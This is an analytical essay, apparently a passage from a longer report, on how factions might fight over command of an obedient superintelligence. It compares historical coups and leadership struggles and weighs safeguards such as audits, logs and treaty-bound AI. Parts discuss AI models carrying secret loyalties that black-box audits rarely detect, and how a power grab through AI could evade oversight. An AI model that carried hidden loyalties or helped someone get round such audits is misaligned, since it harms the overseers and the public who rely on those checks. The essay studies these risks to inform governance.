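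According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe him.

The dispute then went as follows:

- On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was out. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, resigned.
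- Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Murati tried to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video company Twitch.
- On Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned.
- Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board.

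Sutskever, whose vote had made the majority possible, signed the employees' letter. He testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. Murati signed first, although she had told the board about problems with Altman's management, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), 中国企业家杂志's review of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

In June 2026 Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports her remarks along with Toner's testimony that Murati had been waiting to see who would win, without realising that she would decide the outcome. The head of the KGB wrote something similar about the Central Committee members who would not sign the demand for a meeting in 1957.

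The letter worked much like the coups Singh describes. An engineer who resigned alone would just have lost a job, but 700 employees resigning together could have emptied the company, and Microsoft's offer meant they risked little by threatening to do so. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation. The board's decision was lawful, but it gave employees only a vague reason for the dismissal, kept Sutskever's memo to itself, and persuaded no one that the decision would last.

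The board's legal power still won it some concessions. Altman agreed to an investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after the investigators had concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. He might have conceded less if the directors had had no right to dismiss him.

### What an obedient servant would change

Soldiers or staff decided all of these struggles by choosing whom to follow. An obedient superintelligence would check only whether an order met the recognition rule, regardless of Deng's war record or which side was likely to win. A faction could not bluff it with a radio broadcast, so it would be more reliable than many armies. But if it also did the work of OpenAI's 770 employees, nobody could reverse a decision by threatening to quit.

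People who disliked a decision would also have much less time to resist it. The Central Committee's meeting in 1957 opened four days after Khrushchev's opponents first moved against him, and OpenAI's employees needed a weekend to organise. Suppose a bare majority of the council can change the recognition rule, and five members vote to remove the other four. A minute later the servant would have stopped obeying those four, and its robots might already be guarding the building against them. Help of the kind Zhukov gave Khrushchev would come too late if it took even a few hours to arrive.

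The servant's instructions would also have to specify which body has final authority. In 1957, both the Presidium majority and the Central Committee had some claim to it. A servant that treated the Presidium majority's decision as final would have removed Khrushchev on the first day, while one that answered to the Central Committee would have waited. Factions would therefore have good reason to fight over this clause years before any open dispute, when it might still look like a technicality.

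Torigian defines institutions as clear rules plus an impartial third party that enforces them. The Soviet leaders had neither, and OpenAI's directors had the rules but could not make the staff accept the result. An obedient superintelligence could be the enforcer that both lacked. If five of the nine council members voted for a budget, an opponent on the council with friends in the army could not block it. On ordinary questions, the council's votes might be more binding than those of any earlier body.

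That advantage disappears, as with the gunslingers' sheriff, when the vote is about whom the superintelligence obeys. A council could require thirty days' notice to every member and an outside court before any change in whom it obeys, and forbid a majority to shorten the wait. Beria and Altman learned of their removal only when it happened, so advance notice alone would be an improvement.

But the thirty days would help only people who could use the time. Zhukov played for time in 1957 because he had an army and the planes to fetch more voters. Four members with no means of stopping the change could object for the whole month and still lose command. The vote would bind the majority as well only if someone outside the majority's control could stop the change, such as a court whose orders the data-centre operators would obey. A council that had replaced those operators with machinery would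 have to build the power to stop a change into the machinery beforehand, and trust that nobody had tampered with it.

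## Whether such struggles would kill fewer people than wars between states

Many struggles for leadership end with few deaths or none. China's palace guard arrested the Gang of Four without a battle, and the two sides at OpenAI fought with votes and letters. But a handful of struggles have led to killing on the scale of a major war, so the comparison with wars depends a good deal on whether one looks at the typical struggle or at the average death toll across all of them.

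### What the records count

Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's conflict data programme (*UCDP*, 2026), up from 187,000 in 2024 (OPB, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, 2026). About 76,500 of the people killed in 2025 died in deliberate attacks on civilians, and 14,500 died in fights between groups such as drug cartels. The others, about 153,000 according to Rustad's *Conflict Trends* (2026), died in conflicts that involved at least one government. At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

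Uppsala's counts of battle deaths leave out deaths from hunger and disease (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook*). In some wars, hunger and disease kill more people than the fighting does. Uppsala also counts only deaths for which it has some confirmation, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Eight of the 65 conflicts that involved a government in 2025 were between states, the most since records began in 1946. Only 13 of the 65 reached 1,000 battle deaths, though the average was about 2,350.

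Coups kill far fewer people than wars between states. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, gathered data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that people died in just under half of them, so the median attempt killed nobody. These figures cover only violence during the attempt, not what the winners did in later years.

Contests for a throne were very dangerous for the reigning monarch. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. Accidents, battles and killings accounted for 22% of their deaths, and murder alone for 15%, the University of Cambridge reported in 2011. About 10 monarchs were murdered for every 1,000 years of rule, which is at least ten times the murder rate in the most violent countries today. These murders became rarer as laws came to govern the transfer of power, and they were very uncommon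 after the sixteenth century.

Roman emperors fared worse. The undivided empire had 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395. Of these, 43 (62%) were murdered, killed themselves or died in battle, according to a study publicised by Georgia Tech (2020). Joseph Saleh, an engineer there, analysed their reigns with the statistics that engineers use for machine parts. The risk of violent death was highest in an emperor's first year and then fell slowly over the next seven, according to Courthouse News.

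About 227 of Eisner's monarchs, or 15 per cent, were murdered over 1,200 years. A large war can kill more people than that in a day. But neither study includes the soldiers and subjects who died when rivals for a throne raised armies. The War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714), for example, killed several hundred thousand people.

### Coups since 2020

Soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, among other countries, between 2020 and 2025. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who maintain a widely used list of coups, count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. That is a reasonable test of who won, but a week is too short to show how many people will die as a result.

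| Coup | During the attempt | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, February 2021 | No known deaths | Civil war, with at least 50,000 deaths by early 2024 |
| Sudan, October 2021 | Soldiers shot several protesters | War between the two coup leaders from April 2023 |
| Niger, July 2023 | No known deaths | A mutiny in 2026 |
| Gabon, August 2023 | No known deaths | The coup leader won an election in 2025 |
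| Niger, August 2026 (failed) | Several rebel soldiers died | The junta kept power |

allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls the attempt of 29 August the most serious challenge to Niger's junta since it took power. Soldiers tried to enter the presidential palace, and the presidential guard drove them back. The guard then retook an air base with Russian help, a diplomat told the news agency AFP, according to Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*. The mutineers were young soldiers, as ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reported. This fits De Bruin's finding that coups led by junior officers and enlisted men are bloodier than those led by senior officers.

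Sudan is the closest recent match to two co-principals falling out. The army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the commander of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, staged the 2021 coup together. They later quarrelled over how quickly the army would absorb Dagalo's force and who would command it. Carnegie Endowment (2023) traces the war between them partly to Sudan's long history of coups. When Dagalo's men captured the city of El Fasher in 2025, they massacred so many civilians that worldwide deaths from attacks on civilians reached their highest level since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. This struggle did not replace a war with another country, so all its deaths were additional.

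In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) found a similar pattern across sub-Saharan Africa. People who seize power together usually share control of the soldiers, and each fears that another will use the soldiers against him. A ruler who expels his fellow plotters is safer from a coup, but they may go home and start a rebellion. In the first three years after a purge, the expelled plotters and their ethnic group were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they shared power.

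A risk can still be small after increasing sixteenfold. For example, if a group had a 0.2% chance of rebelling while in the government, it would have a 3.2% chance after a purge. Roessler's evidence is also limited to ethnic politics in one region. Keeping every group in the government has its own risk. The Peace Research Institute Oslo describes Roessler's later book as arguing that rulers face a trap, because a ruler who brings in more groups leaves less for the original plotters, who may then stage a coup.

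De Bruin studied 377 coup attempts for a book and found that most did not lead to civil war. But Spain's civil war began with a half-failed coup in July 1936 and killed about half a million people. One such war among 377 attempts would raise the average death toll by about 1,300 per attempt.

### Why the typical struggle is a poor guide

In a hypothetical set of 100 struggles, 90 kill 10 people each, nine kill 10,000 each and one kills five million. The median death toll is 10, but the mean is about 51,000 because one struggle accounts for 98% of the 5,090,900 deaths.

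If 100 wars each killed 30,000 people, the median war would be 3,000 times as deadly as the median struggle. But the wars would kill three million people in all, about two million fewer than the struggles. With these figures, the struggles would be less deadly on average than the wars only if fewer than about one struggle in 170 killed five million people.

Rare disasters are also easy to miss. If one struggle in 100 is catastrophic, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 20 will be. Several bloodless struggles in a row would therefore be weak evidence that the next one will be bloodless. Even that evidence might not be available, because there might be only one struggle for command of a superintelligence.

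Deaths in wars between states are just as concentrated in a few conflicts. The Correlates of War project attributes about 16.6 million combat deaths to the Second World War, and the two world wars killed more soldiers than all other wars between states since 1816 combined. A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and some researchers think the famine afterwards could kill billions. A struggle that prevented such a war would save more people than all the coups in history have killed. Even a bloody fight inside a council could therefore be the better option for governments on the edge of nuclear war.

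### Reasons to expect fewer deaths

Rivals who share command of a superintelligence would have reason to spare its data centres, much as people who stage a coup usually want to take over a working government. The large share of coups without deaths supports this, but such restraint can break down when neither side wins quickly. In Sudan, the forces of Burhan and Dagalo destroyed much of Khartoum, although both men wanted to rule from it.

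A struggle among nine people would also start with few participants and no mass armies. That seems to have been enough to prevent any deaths in Gabon, but it wasn't in Indonesia. On the night of 30 September 1965, a group of plotters killed six generals in a failed attempt to seize control of the army's leadership. General Suharto, who took charge of the response, blamed the Communist Party. Over the following months, soldiers and local militias killed about 500,000 people, and perhaps many more. A record of the coup attempt alone would leave out these killings and include only about a dozen deaths.

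Better forecasts of who would win should also make these struggles less deadly, and De Bruin's data support this. Coups against military regimes are less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships. De Bruin argues that this is because military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed, and care more about the damage that fighting it would do. A superintelligence that all nine members trusted could warn a faction much more accurately that it was going to lose. The forecast would make a battle less likely, but the winners would also learn from it that they had nothing to fear from resistance, so it would give them no reason to be gentle afterwards.

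Abundance could remove another motive for killing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers it possible that advanced AI will create enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. King Leopold II's agents in the Congo brutalised villagers to make them collect rubber, and a ruler with robots would not need their labour. But the Indonesian army killed people it saw as political enemies, and greater wealth would not have made them less threatening to Suharto.

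### Reasons to expect more deaths

Someone who loses command of a superintelligence may lose it for good, so he has reason to fight on when an ordinary politician would give up. De Bruin's study also supports this, since military rulers tend to fare better after a coup than other dictators and so have less reason to hold on to power by any means. Coups against them may therefore be less bloody as much because defeat is safer as because the outcome is easier to forecast. A superintelligence might improve the forecasts without making defeat safer.

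Haste is a further danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed. It lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real decision, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier choice. On the first day many of the advisers wanted air strikes, and it took them most of a week to settle on a blockade.

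Most coups end within days, which leaves supporters on both sides less time to arm themselves, so speed probably saves lives when people are deciding whom to obey. But having to decide quickly whether to use a destructive weapon probably makes deaths more likely, and a struggle for a superintelligence that controlled weapons could involve both decisions in the same hour.

A faction whose orders went to machines would also not need willing soldiers. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the parliament building, and only three people died in the streets. In Beijing in 1989, one army commander refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators, but other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Refusal has sometimes prevented a massacre, though not reliably, and a superintelligence that obeyed every valid order would remove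 that protection. But a machine that did not fear for its life could arrest people whom a frightened conscript would shoot.

The evidence on people without leverage is harder to interpret. In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov studied Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 and found that coups tended to increase repression, especially when the overthrown government was left-wing. They attribute the difference to unions and similar organisations that could bring large numbers of people into the streets. A population that could not resist might therefore suffer less violence while a new ruler established himself, because he would have less to fear from it. But it would also be unable to stop him if he later decided to harm it.

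Another study, *Differences Matter*, covers coups from 1960 to 2010 and measures protection from abuses such as torture and political killing. This protection declined when a dictatorship replaced a democracy, though the effect faded with time. Civilian-led regimes were more repressive than military ones in the year after they took power, so it is not safe to assume that a council of politicians or executives would behave better than generals.

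### Killing after the struggle is over

Soviet police recorded 681,692 executions in 1937 and 1938. That is about 341,000 a year, more than all the deaths from organised violence that Uppsala counted worldwide in 2025. The police count leaves out people who died in camps or under interrogation. In 2002 the economist Michael Ellman estimated that repression killed between 950,000 and 1.2 million people in those two years.

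Very few of the dead had competed for power. The police shot about 387,000 people in an operation against former rich peasants, criminals and other supposed enemies, and 247,000 in operations aimed mainly at national minorities such as Poles and Germans. These operations accounted for 93% of the executions. For each of the 98 Central Committee members whom Stalin had shot, nearly 7,000 other people died, so judging the struggle among Soviet leaders only by its effect on them would miss almost all of the killing.

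Stalin had already defeated his main rivals by 1937. Historians such as Oleg Khlevniuk argue that he carried out the terror because he expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might help the enemy from inside. If so, he was powerful but did not feel safe. How relevant the terror is to a ruler with an obedient superintelligence depends on whether such a ruler would feel safe, and what he would do if he did.

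### Whether secure power improves a ruler

Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that most rulers would be kinder if their power were truly secure (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Herd starts from the premise that most people wish others more good than harm, but that their behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances and competition brings out the worst in them. A king who expects his enemies to torture his family if he loses the throne, for example, will do terrible things to keep it. Herd argues that no ruler in history has been secure, so the cruelty of past rulers is only indirect evidence of how a secure ruler would behave.

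Herd argues that sole command of a superintelligence would free a ruler from threats, from the need to exploit anyone and from the ignorance that comes from being surrounded by flatterers. Generosity would require almost no sacrifice. Herd expects that over decades or centuries of safety such a ruler would reflect, listen to critics and improve, and concludes that "secure power probably purifies". Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%. In the remaining 1% to 10% of cases, a truly horrible person gains command, such as a sadist whom no amount of comfort or information would change. Herd says he is very uncertain about all this.

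The other side of the exchange comes from the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. The two revised their statements in response to each other about ten times in a month before publishing Herd and cousin_it (2026), *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* In cousin_it's view, abuse depends mostly on how much more power the ruler has than his subjects. Leopold II, for example, was good to Belgians while his agents terrorised the Congolese. A ruler who did not need people's labour might treat them as the early United States treated Native Americans, when it wanted their land but not their labour. Even a very rich ruler could prefer to give his resources to new creatures of his own design, and a well-meaning one could still force his religion or ideology on everybody.

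Herd replies that greed drove both of these cases, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would have no need to take anyone's land. In his view, far more people have died under dictators from ignorance and bad management than from malice. In one of his examples, a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. An honest superintelligence would have told the leaders in Moscow that the plan could not work.

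But a ruler has to want the truth. In the summer of 1959, Marshal Peng Dehuai wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao purged him and continued the Leap, and the famine killed millions more people over the next year. Cousin_it expects rulers to demand an AI that agrees with them, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask his AI explicitly to flatter him and would remember asking, which would make self-deception harder. But Mao also knew what he had done to Peng, and he still didn't change his mind for more than a year.

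Rulers who became safer did not always kill fewer people. Franco's regime executed tens of thousands of people after winning Spain's civil war and far fewer in later decades, which fits Herd's argument. Stalin, however, was much safer in 1937 than in 1927 and killed far more people. Herd could fairly answer that Stalin still feared a war and a plot, but every past ruler feared something, so that answer would make the theory very hard to test.

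One reader of the exchange asked whether a three-year-old whose every wish an AI granted would grow into a good adult. Comfort may remove some reasons to mature along with some reasons to be cruel. Another reader objected that most people would call someone who hurts others whenever it benefits him a bad person, and that removing the benefit does not make him good. Herd answers that an ordinary amount of empathy is enough when kindness requires almost no sacrifice. That seems right for food and medicine, which a ruler could provide with one order. It is less convincing for the freedom to oppose him, because allowing that would still mean giving up something he cares about.

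Herd also accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, which is a reason to worry about how a ruler gains command. Suppose each of the nine members has a 2% chance of being a horrible person. If they drew lots for sole command, the chance of a horrible ruler would be 2%. If a horrible member were five times as likely as each of the others to win a struggle, the chance would be about 7%, before allowing for what the struggle did to the winner's character. Herd's range of 1% to 10% refers to the people most likely to gain command, so it probably includes some of this effect.

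He thinks that a small, cooperative group would be safer than one person if the superintelligence prevented its members from gaining anything by fighting each other. Averaging the wishes of nine people would leave one sadist with little influence. Cousin_it is more worried about several rulers who compete, because helping ordinary people uses up resources and the rulers who care least about them would tend to win. Herd answers that even 1% of a fast-growing economy would make everyone richer than ever, while cousin_it thinks that competition can use up any amount of wealth. Both views suggest that a council would be worse if its members were still fighting than if they had stopped.

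Even on Herd's figures, the expected death toll could be terrible. If a horrible ruler killed one person in ten, about 800 million people would die, so a 1% to 10% chance of that means 8 to 80 million expected deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 70 to 85 million, including deaths from hunger and disease. Herd does not present sole command as safe, and both he and cousin_it would prefer AI with good values of its own, or a pause. They disagree about whether, if neither is possible, it would be worse for a few people or a great many to command superintelligent AI. Herd fears that with many owners somebody would eventually build a weapon that nobody could stop, whereas cousin_it expects defences to improve along with the weapons.

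### Whether deaths are the right measure

Counting deaths would also leave out the harm done if a horrible ruler kept people alive and made them suffer, or if a mediocre one never let them choose another ruler.

One way to compare such losses with deaths is to measure both in years of life. Suppose that living permanently under one person's command makes each year of life 1% worse. With eight billion people, the loss is equal to 80 million years of life every year. A war that kills a million people who would each have lived another 40 years takes away 40 million years of life. After six months, the bloodless capture would have done as much harm as the war, and the harm would continue. The 1% is invented, and someone who would gladly give up elections for a cure for cancer might think the change made life better.

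Roughly seven in ten people already live under some form of autocracy, according to V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's political systems. Many of them might lose little at first, and some would be better off under a generous ruler than under their current government. But dictatorships have so far ended. South Korea, Portugal and Taiwan all became democracies within a lifetime, partly because rulers grew old, lost wars or needed the cooperation of people who wanted change. A ruler whose superintelligence kept him healthy and did his subjects' work would face none of these pressures. If he made a serious moral mistake, such as ignoring the suffering of conscious machines, nobody else could correct it.

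Counting only deaths would also mean advising surrender to every faction that looked likely to win, because resistance gets people killed. Finland refused to give Stalin territory in 1939 and lost about 25,000 people in the war that followed, but it stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed that autumn to his demands for military bases. Soviet troops took over all three countries the next summer with almost no fighting, and in June 1941 Soviet police deported more than 40,000 of their people in about a week. The three countries regained their independence in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. People who surrendered to a faction with sole command of a superintelligence could not count on that faction ever becoming so weak.

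## Removing the motive to fight and protecting those who lose

One way to prevent a struggle for command is to build a superintelligence that nobody commands. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed building one that would act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

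In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his order but defeat its purpose, so a good helper would consider what he would have chosen if he had known. The AI would work out such improved wishes for everyone alive and act only where they largely agreed. In his sketch, stopping something takes less agreement than bringing it about, and a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

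Under Yudkowsky's plan, a seat on the council would be worth very little, because each member would have only as much influence over the superintelligence as any of about eight billion other people. Anyone who pushed a member out would have no more than that. If nine members instead commanded it equally, each would have 11% of the influence and could hope to gain all of it.

### Advice fit for an enemy

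Yudkowsky knew that some people would object. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world. Other people may advise the programmers what to do about Dennis, but the programmers delete each adviser's name from the advice before reading it. Because advisers cannot ask for the world themselves, they have no reason to recommend giving it to Dennis.

In a second thought experiment, members of al-Qaeda are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear ruining the future of Islam with it. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that each side would accept from the other. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to distrust his present opinions and consult the wiser wishes of the whole world. Yudkowsky says he follows this advice himself.

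The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) using the example of a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist. Neither would like a compromise that let girls go to school only until ninth grade. But each believes that better-informed people would share their view, so both could accept a superintelligence guided by what humanity would want if it were wiser. Bostrom adds that fighting over the first superintelligence would hinder the cooperation needed to make it safe.

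But at least one of these two people is wrong about what wiser people would want. Whoever is wrong accepts the plan only because of that mistake. If they discovered it before the AI was running, they would have a reason to stop the AI.

Yudkowsky also asked whether AI projects would still have anything to fight over if all of them were cautious and none wanted to own the world. He wrote that he didn't know, but he thought such projects could agree not to care while they were unsure. That seems optimistic if the projects belong to rival governments with armies.

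### Who counts as humanity

Someone still has to decide whose wishes the AI consults. Bostrom asks whether to include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. He suggests starting with all adults alive when somebody creates the AI and letting their improved wishes decide whether to include anyone else. If the starting list includes digital minds, a person able to make a trillion copies of himself could pack the list with them, much as a faction packs a council with its supporters.

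The method of working out people's wishes is also worth fighting over. Yudkowsky concedes that 80% of humanity might turn out to want to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out in advance, because programmers who built in guarantees of their preferred result would be taking over the world themselves. A group that expected to be in the 20% would have good reason to fight over the method before anyone switched the AI on.

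The programmers might also try several versions until they found one they liked. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries and thinks sixteen would be far too many. If each version had a 10% chance of favouring the programmers' own side, three tries would give them a 27% chance of finding one that did, and sixteen tries an 81% chance. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would approve or veto the predicted outcome. A faction that controlled the judge could keep vetoing until it got a version that suited it, unless somebody limited it to three versions.

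People who are willing to share with all of humanity are unlikely to fight each other for command anyway, while someone like Dennis would reject the plan. It even increases what he would gain from a successful plot, because his lawful influence would fall from one ninth to one eight-billionth, but he would still get everything if he captured the project before the launch. The plan removes the motive to fight only after the AI is running and nobody can change it, so the months before the launch could be very dangerous.

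Nobody knows how to build such an AI either. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, Yudkowsky recommends it only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can make an AI pursue complicated goals.

A council could adopt a smaller version by setting part of the prize aside under a fixed rule. In the contest model, nine equal rivals for a prize worth 100 spend a total of 89. If the rule first gave 80 to the public, they would spend about 18 competing for the remaining 20. But a majority able to repeal the rule could take the 80 back. The rule would work better for money and medicine than for control of police and weapons.

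### Logs, audits and many eyes

If command is still worth taking, the council can try to make plotting visible, as the open logs in *AI 2027* do. Forethought recommends that AIs refuse to help anyone get around a project's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI. It also wants companies to record how their own staff use AI and review the records later, because a plot can look harmless in any single conversation. For example, lobbying a legislator is legal, and an engineer has to find a weakness in a computer system before repairing or exploiting it.

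Forethought would go further and have AIs alert independent people when someone asks them for help with a coup. Such reports would be useful to a council, but a member could try to trick the AI into reporting an innocent rival.

Forethought wants outside auditors to look for secret loyalties by examining a model's inner workings, its training data, and the training code with its full change history. Different teams would control different stages of development. The developer would also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several places to expose any later tampering. The fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty the model already had by then.

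Early tests of audits are discouraging. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could examine a model only from outside rarely detected a secret loyalty, and their success rate stayed low even when they knew whom the model served, though it did improve. Monitoring the training data worked well. A council's auditors could start by suspecting its nine members, but an engineer or a foreign government could also be responsible.

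Even weak audits help if they are independent. If each of the nine members sent an auditor with a 10% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, there would be a 61% chance that at least one auditor found it. If all nine used the same tools, the chance could be close to 10%. But more auditors mean more false alarms. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a sound system, there would be a 37% chance that at least one did. The council would have to settle in advance how many auditors must agree before anybody shuts the servant down.

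Forethought also wants to spread access to the most capable AI, so that nobody can outthink everyone else. It would share strategic advice with legislators from every major party, auditors, company employees and sometimes foreign governments, but keep weapons research under tighter control. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gave part of the reason in a December 2025 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She said that societies developed their checks and balances over centuries for people working at human speed, and that a leader with a vast AI workforce might get around them. She would therefore give the best AI to courts, legislatures and investigative journalists as well as the executive.

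She is also wary of putting all AI development into one international project. She prefers a body that hires several competing developers, modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. If nine governments followed this model, each would have a share in several systems, and a faction that captured one developer would not control the rest.

### When a leader removes the checks

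Someone already powerful may be able to dismiss the people who watch him. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside the government. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night without that notice. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

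Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but thinks some would survive because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. This argument seemed stronger when Forethought made it in April 2025 than it did ten months later, when Secretary Hegseth tried to make Anthropic drop its last two restrictions. Still, the contract delayed the government and made the dispute public.

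Forethought argues more convincingly that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came along. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story, for example, gives his AIs a secret loyalty before he has decided whether to use it. Even imperfect safeguards could deter such people. In the earlier example, a member who held a ninth of the prize and risked only his seat would gain on average from any plot with more than an 11% chance of success. If a safeguard lowered his chance from 20% to 8%, he would lose on average by plotting.

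A determined leader with much better AI than his auditors may be able to fool them. A clean audit would then do harm by reassuring the people he had deceived. Hadshar adds that measures against particular kinds of power grab could make another person's attempt more likely to succeed. If audits stopped a company's executives from capturing its AI but nobody watched the president, the audits might mainly help him.

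### Why losers accept defeat

The council could also accept that somebody will lose, and try to make losing bearable. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". He argued that losers obey the result because they expect to do better by waiting for another chance than by fighting now.

Suppose two factions compete for command in each of two terms. The faction in command gets 10 each term and the other gets 2. A faction that accepts losing the first vote gets 2 now and, if it has an even chance of winning the second, can expect another 6, for a total of 8. If it fights instead, it has a 40% chance of holding command for both terms, which would be worth 20, and otherwise gets nothing. After subtracting 1 for losses from fighting, it can expect only 7, so it accepts defeat.

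If the winner rigs the rules so that the loser has only a 10% chance next time, accepting defeat is worth just 4.8 to the loser, so it fights. If the loser were guaranteed 4 instead of 2 whenever it was out of command, accepting defeat would be worth 8.6, and it would do so even with only a 10% chance next time.

Przeworski and Fernando Limongi later found that, up to the 1990s, no democracy richer than Argentina in 1975 had ever collapsed. One explanation is that losers in a rich country already live well and would risk a great deal by fighting. A superintelligence could make all nine members extremely rich, which should make the losers less likely to fight. However, regular elections give the losers hope only if the winner cannot use his term to abolish elections. One term in command of a superintelligence might be long enough to do so, and the losers would then depend entirely on what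 they were guaranteed.

Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), explains how rivals can hold a ruler to such limits. A ruler can abuse one group as long as the others stand by, and he can pay them to stand by. To stop him, the groups need to agree in advance which acts they will all resist, even when only one group is the victim. A constitution helps by showing everybody which acts those are.

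Weingast's example is England in the 1680s. Charles II rewrote the charters of towns that elected members of Parliament, which drove his Whig opponents out of local power, and the Tories let him. His brother, James II, then used similar methods against the Tories. In 1688 leaders from the two parties invited William of Orange to invade, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 set out limits that both parties were prepared to defend.

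The nine could agree on a limit of this kind, such as treating any change to the recognition rule without notice as an attack on all of them. Everyone would have to be able to recognise a breach at once, because members would argue for weeks over a phrase like "abuse of power". But James fell because officers and officials deserted him and William brought an army. If a faction commanded a superintelligence that needed no officers, the other members could agree on when to resist and still have no means to do so.

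### What happens to rulers who step down

Rulers who expect prison or death when they lose power have a reason to keep fighting. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that before 1998, rulers who had presided over atrocities went into exile about as often as other rulers. In October of that year, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, at the request of a Spanish judge, and other courts began to pursue former rulers abroad. Since then, rulers responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely than others to go into exile. Krcmaric argues that the threat of prosecution makes them fight longer but also discourages some rulers from committing atrocities. A promise of safety might therefore shorten a struggle but also encourage a faction to be more ruthless at the start.

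President Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted a safe exit to Nigeria in August 2003, when rebels were in his capital. The warring sides signed a peace agreement a week later. In March 2006 Nigeria gave in to pressure and handed him over, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for his crimes in Sierra Leone. His departure probably saved many lives in Liberia, but his imprisonment may make other rulers less willing to accept such an offer.

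Pinochet had a better guarantee at home. He gave up the presidency in 1990 after losing a referendum, but he commanded the army for another eight years. When investigators looked into army payments to his son in 1993, soldiers in combat gear appeared on the streets of Santiago, and the government backed down. Chile's promise to leave him alone held partly because he could still use the army to punish anyone who broke it.

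A defeated co-principal would be more like Taylor, because the winner would command something far stronger than any army the loser could keep. In the two-term example, suppose the loser's share of 4 depended on the winner's word, and a broken promise left him with nothing. He would need to be at least 81% sure of that word to give up without a fight. Herd might reply that a ruler with a superintelligence could keep his promises while giving up almost nothing, but the loser would be relying on the winner's goodwill for the rest of his life.

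### Binding the servant before anyone wins

The superintelligence itself would be the best enforcer available, if the council could bind it to the promise before anyone knew who would need it. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) make a similar proposal for governments, whose AIs would carry out orders loyally but refuse any action that broke a particular treaty. They suggest that this could make promises to share the benefits of AI almost irrevocable. Countries that are behind in AI have little reason to trust such promises today.

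The treaty could protect the life, freedom and property of any of the nine who lost command, and guarantee them an agreed income. It would not need to give the loser any say over the servant, so the winner would give up very little. It should cover all nine, because private pacts between a few of them could make purges easier.

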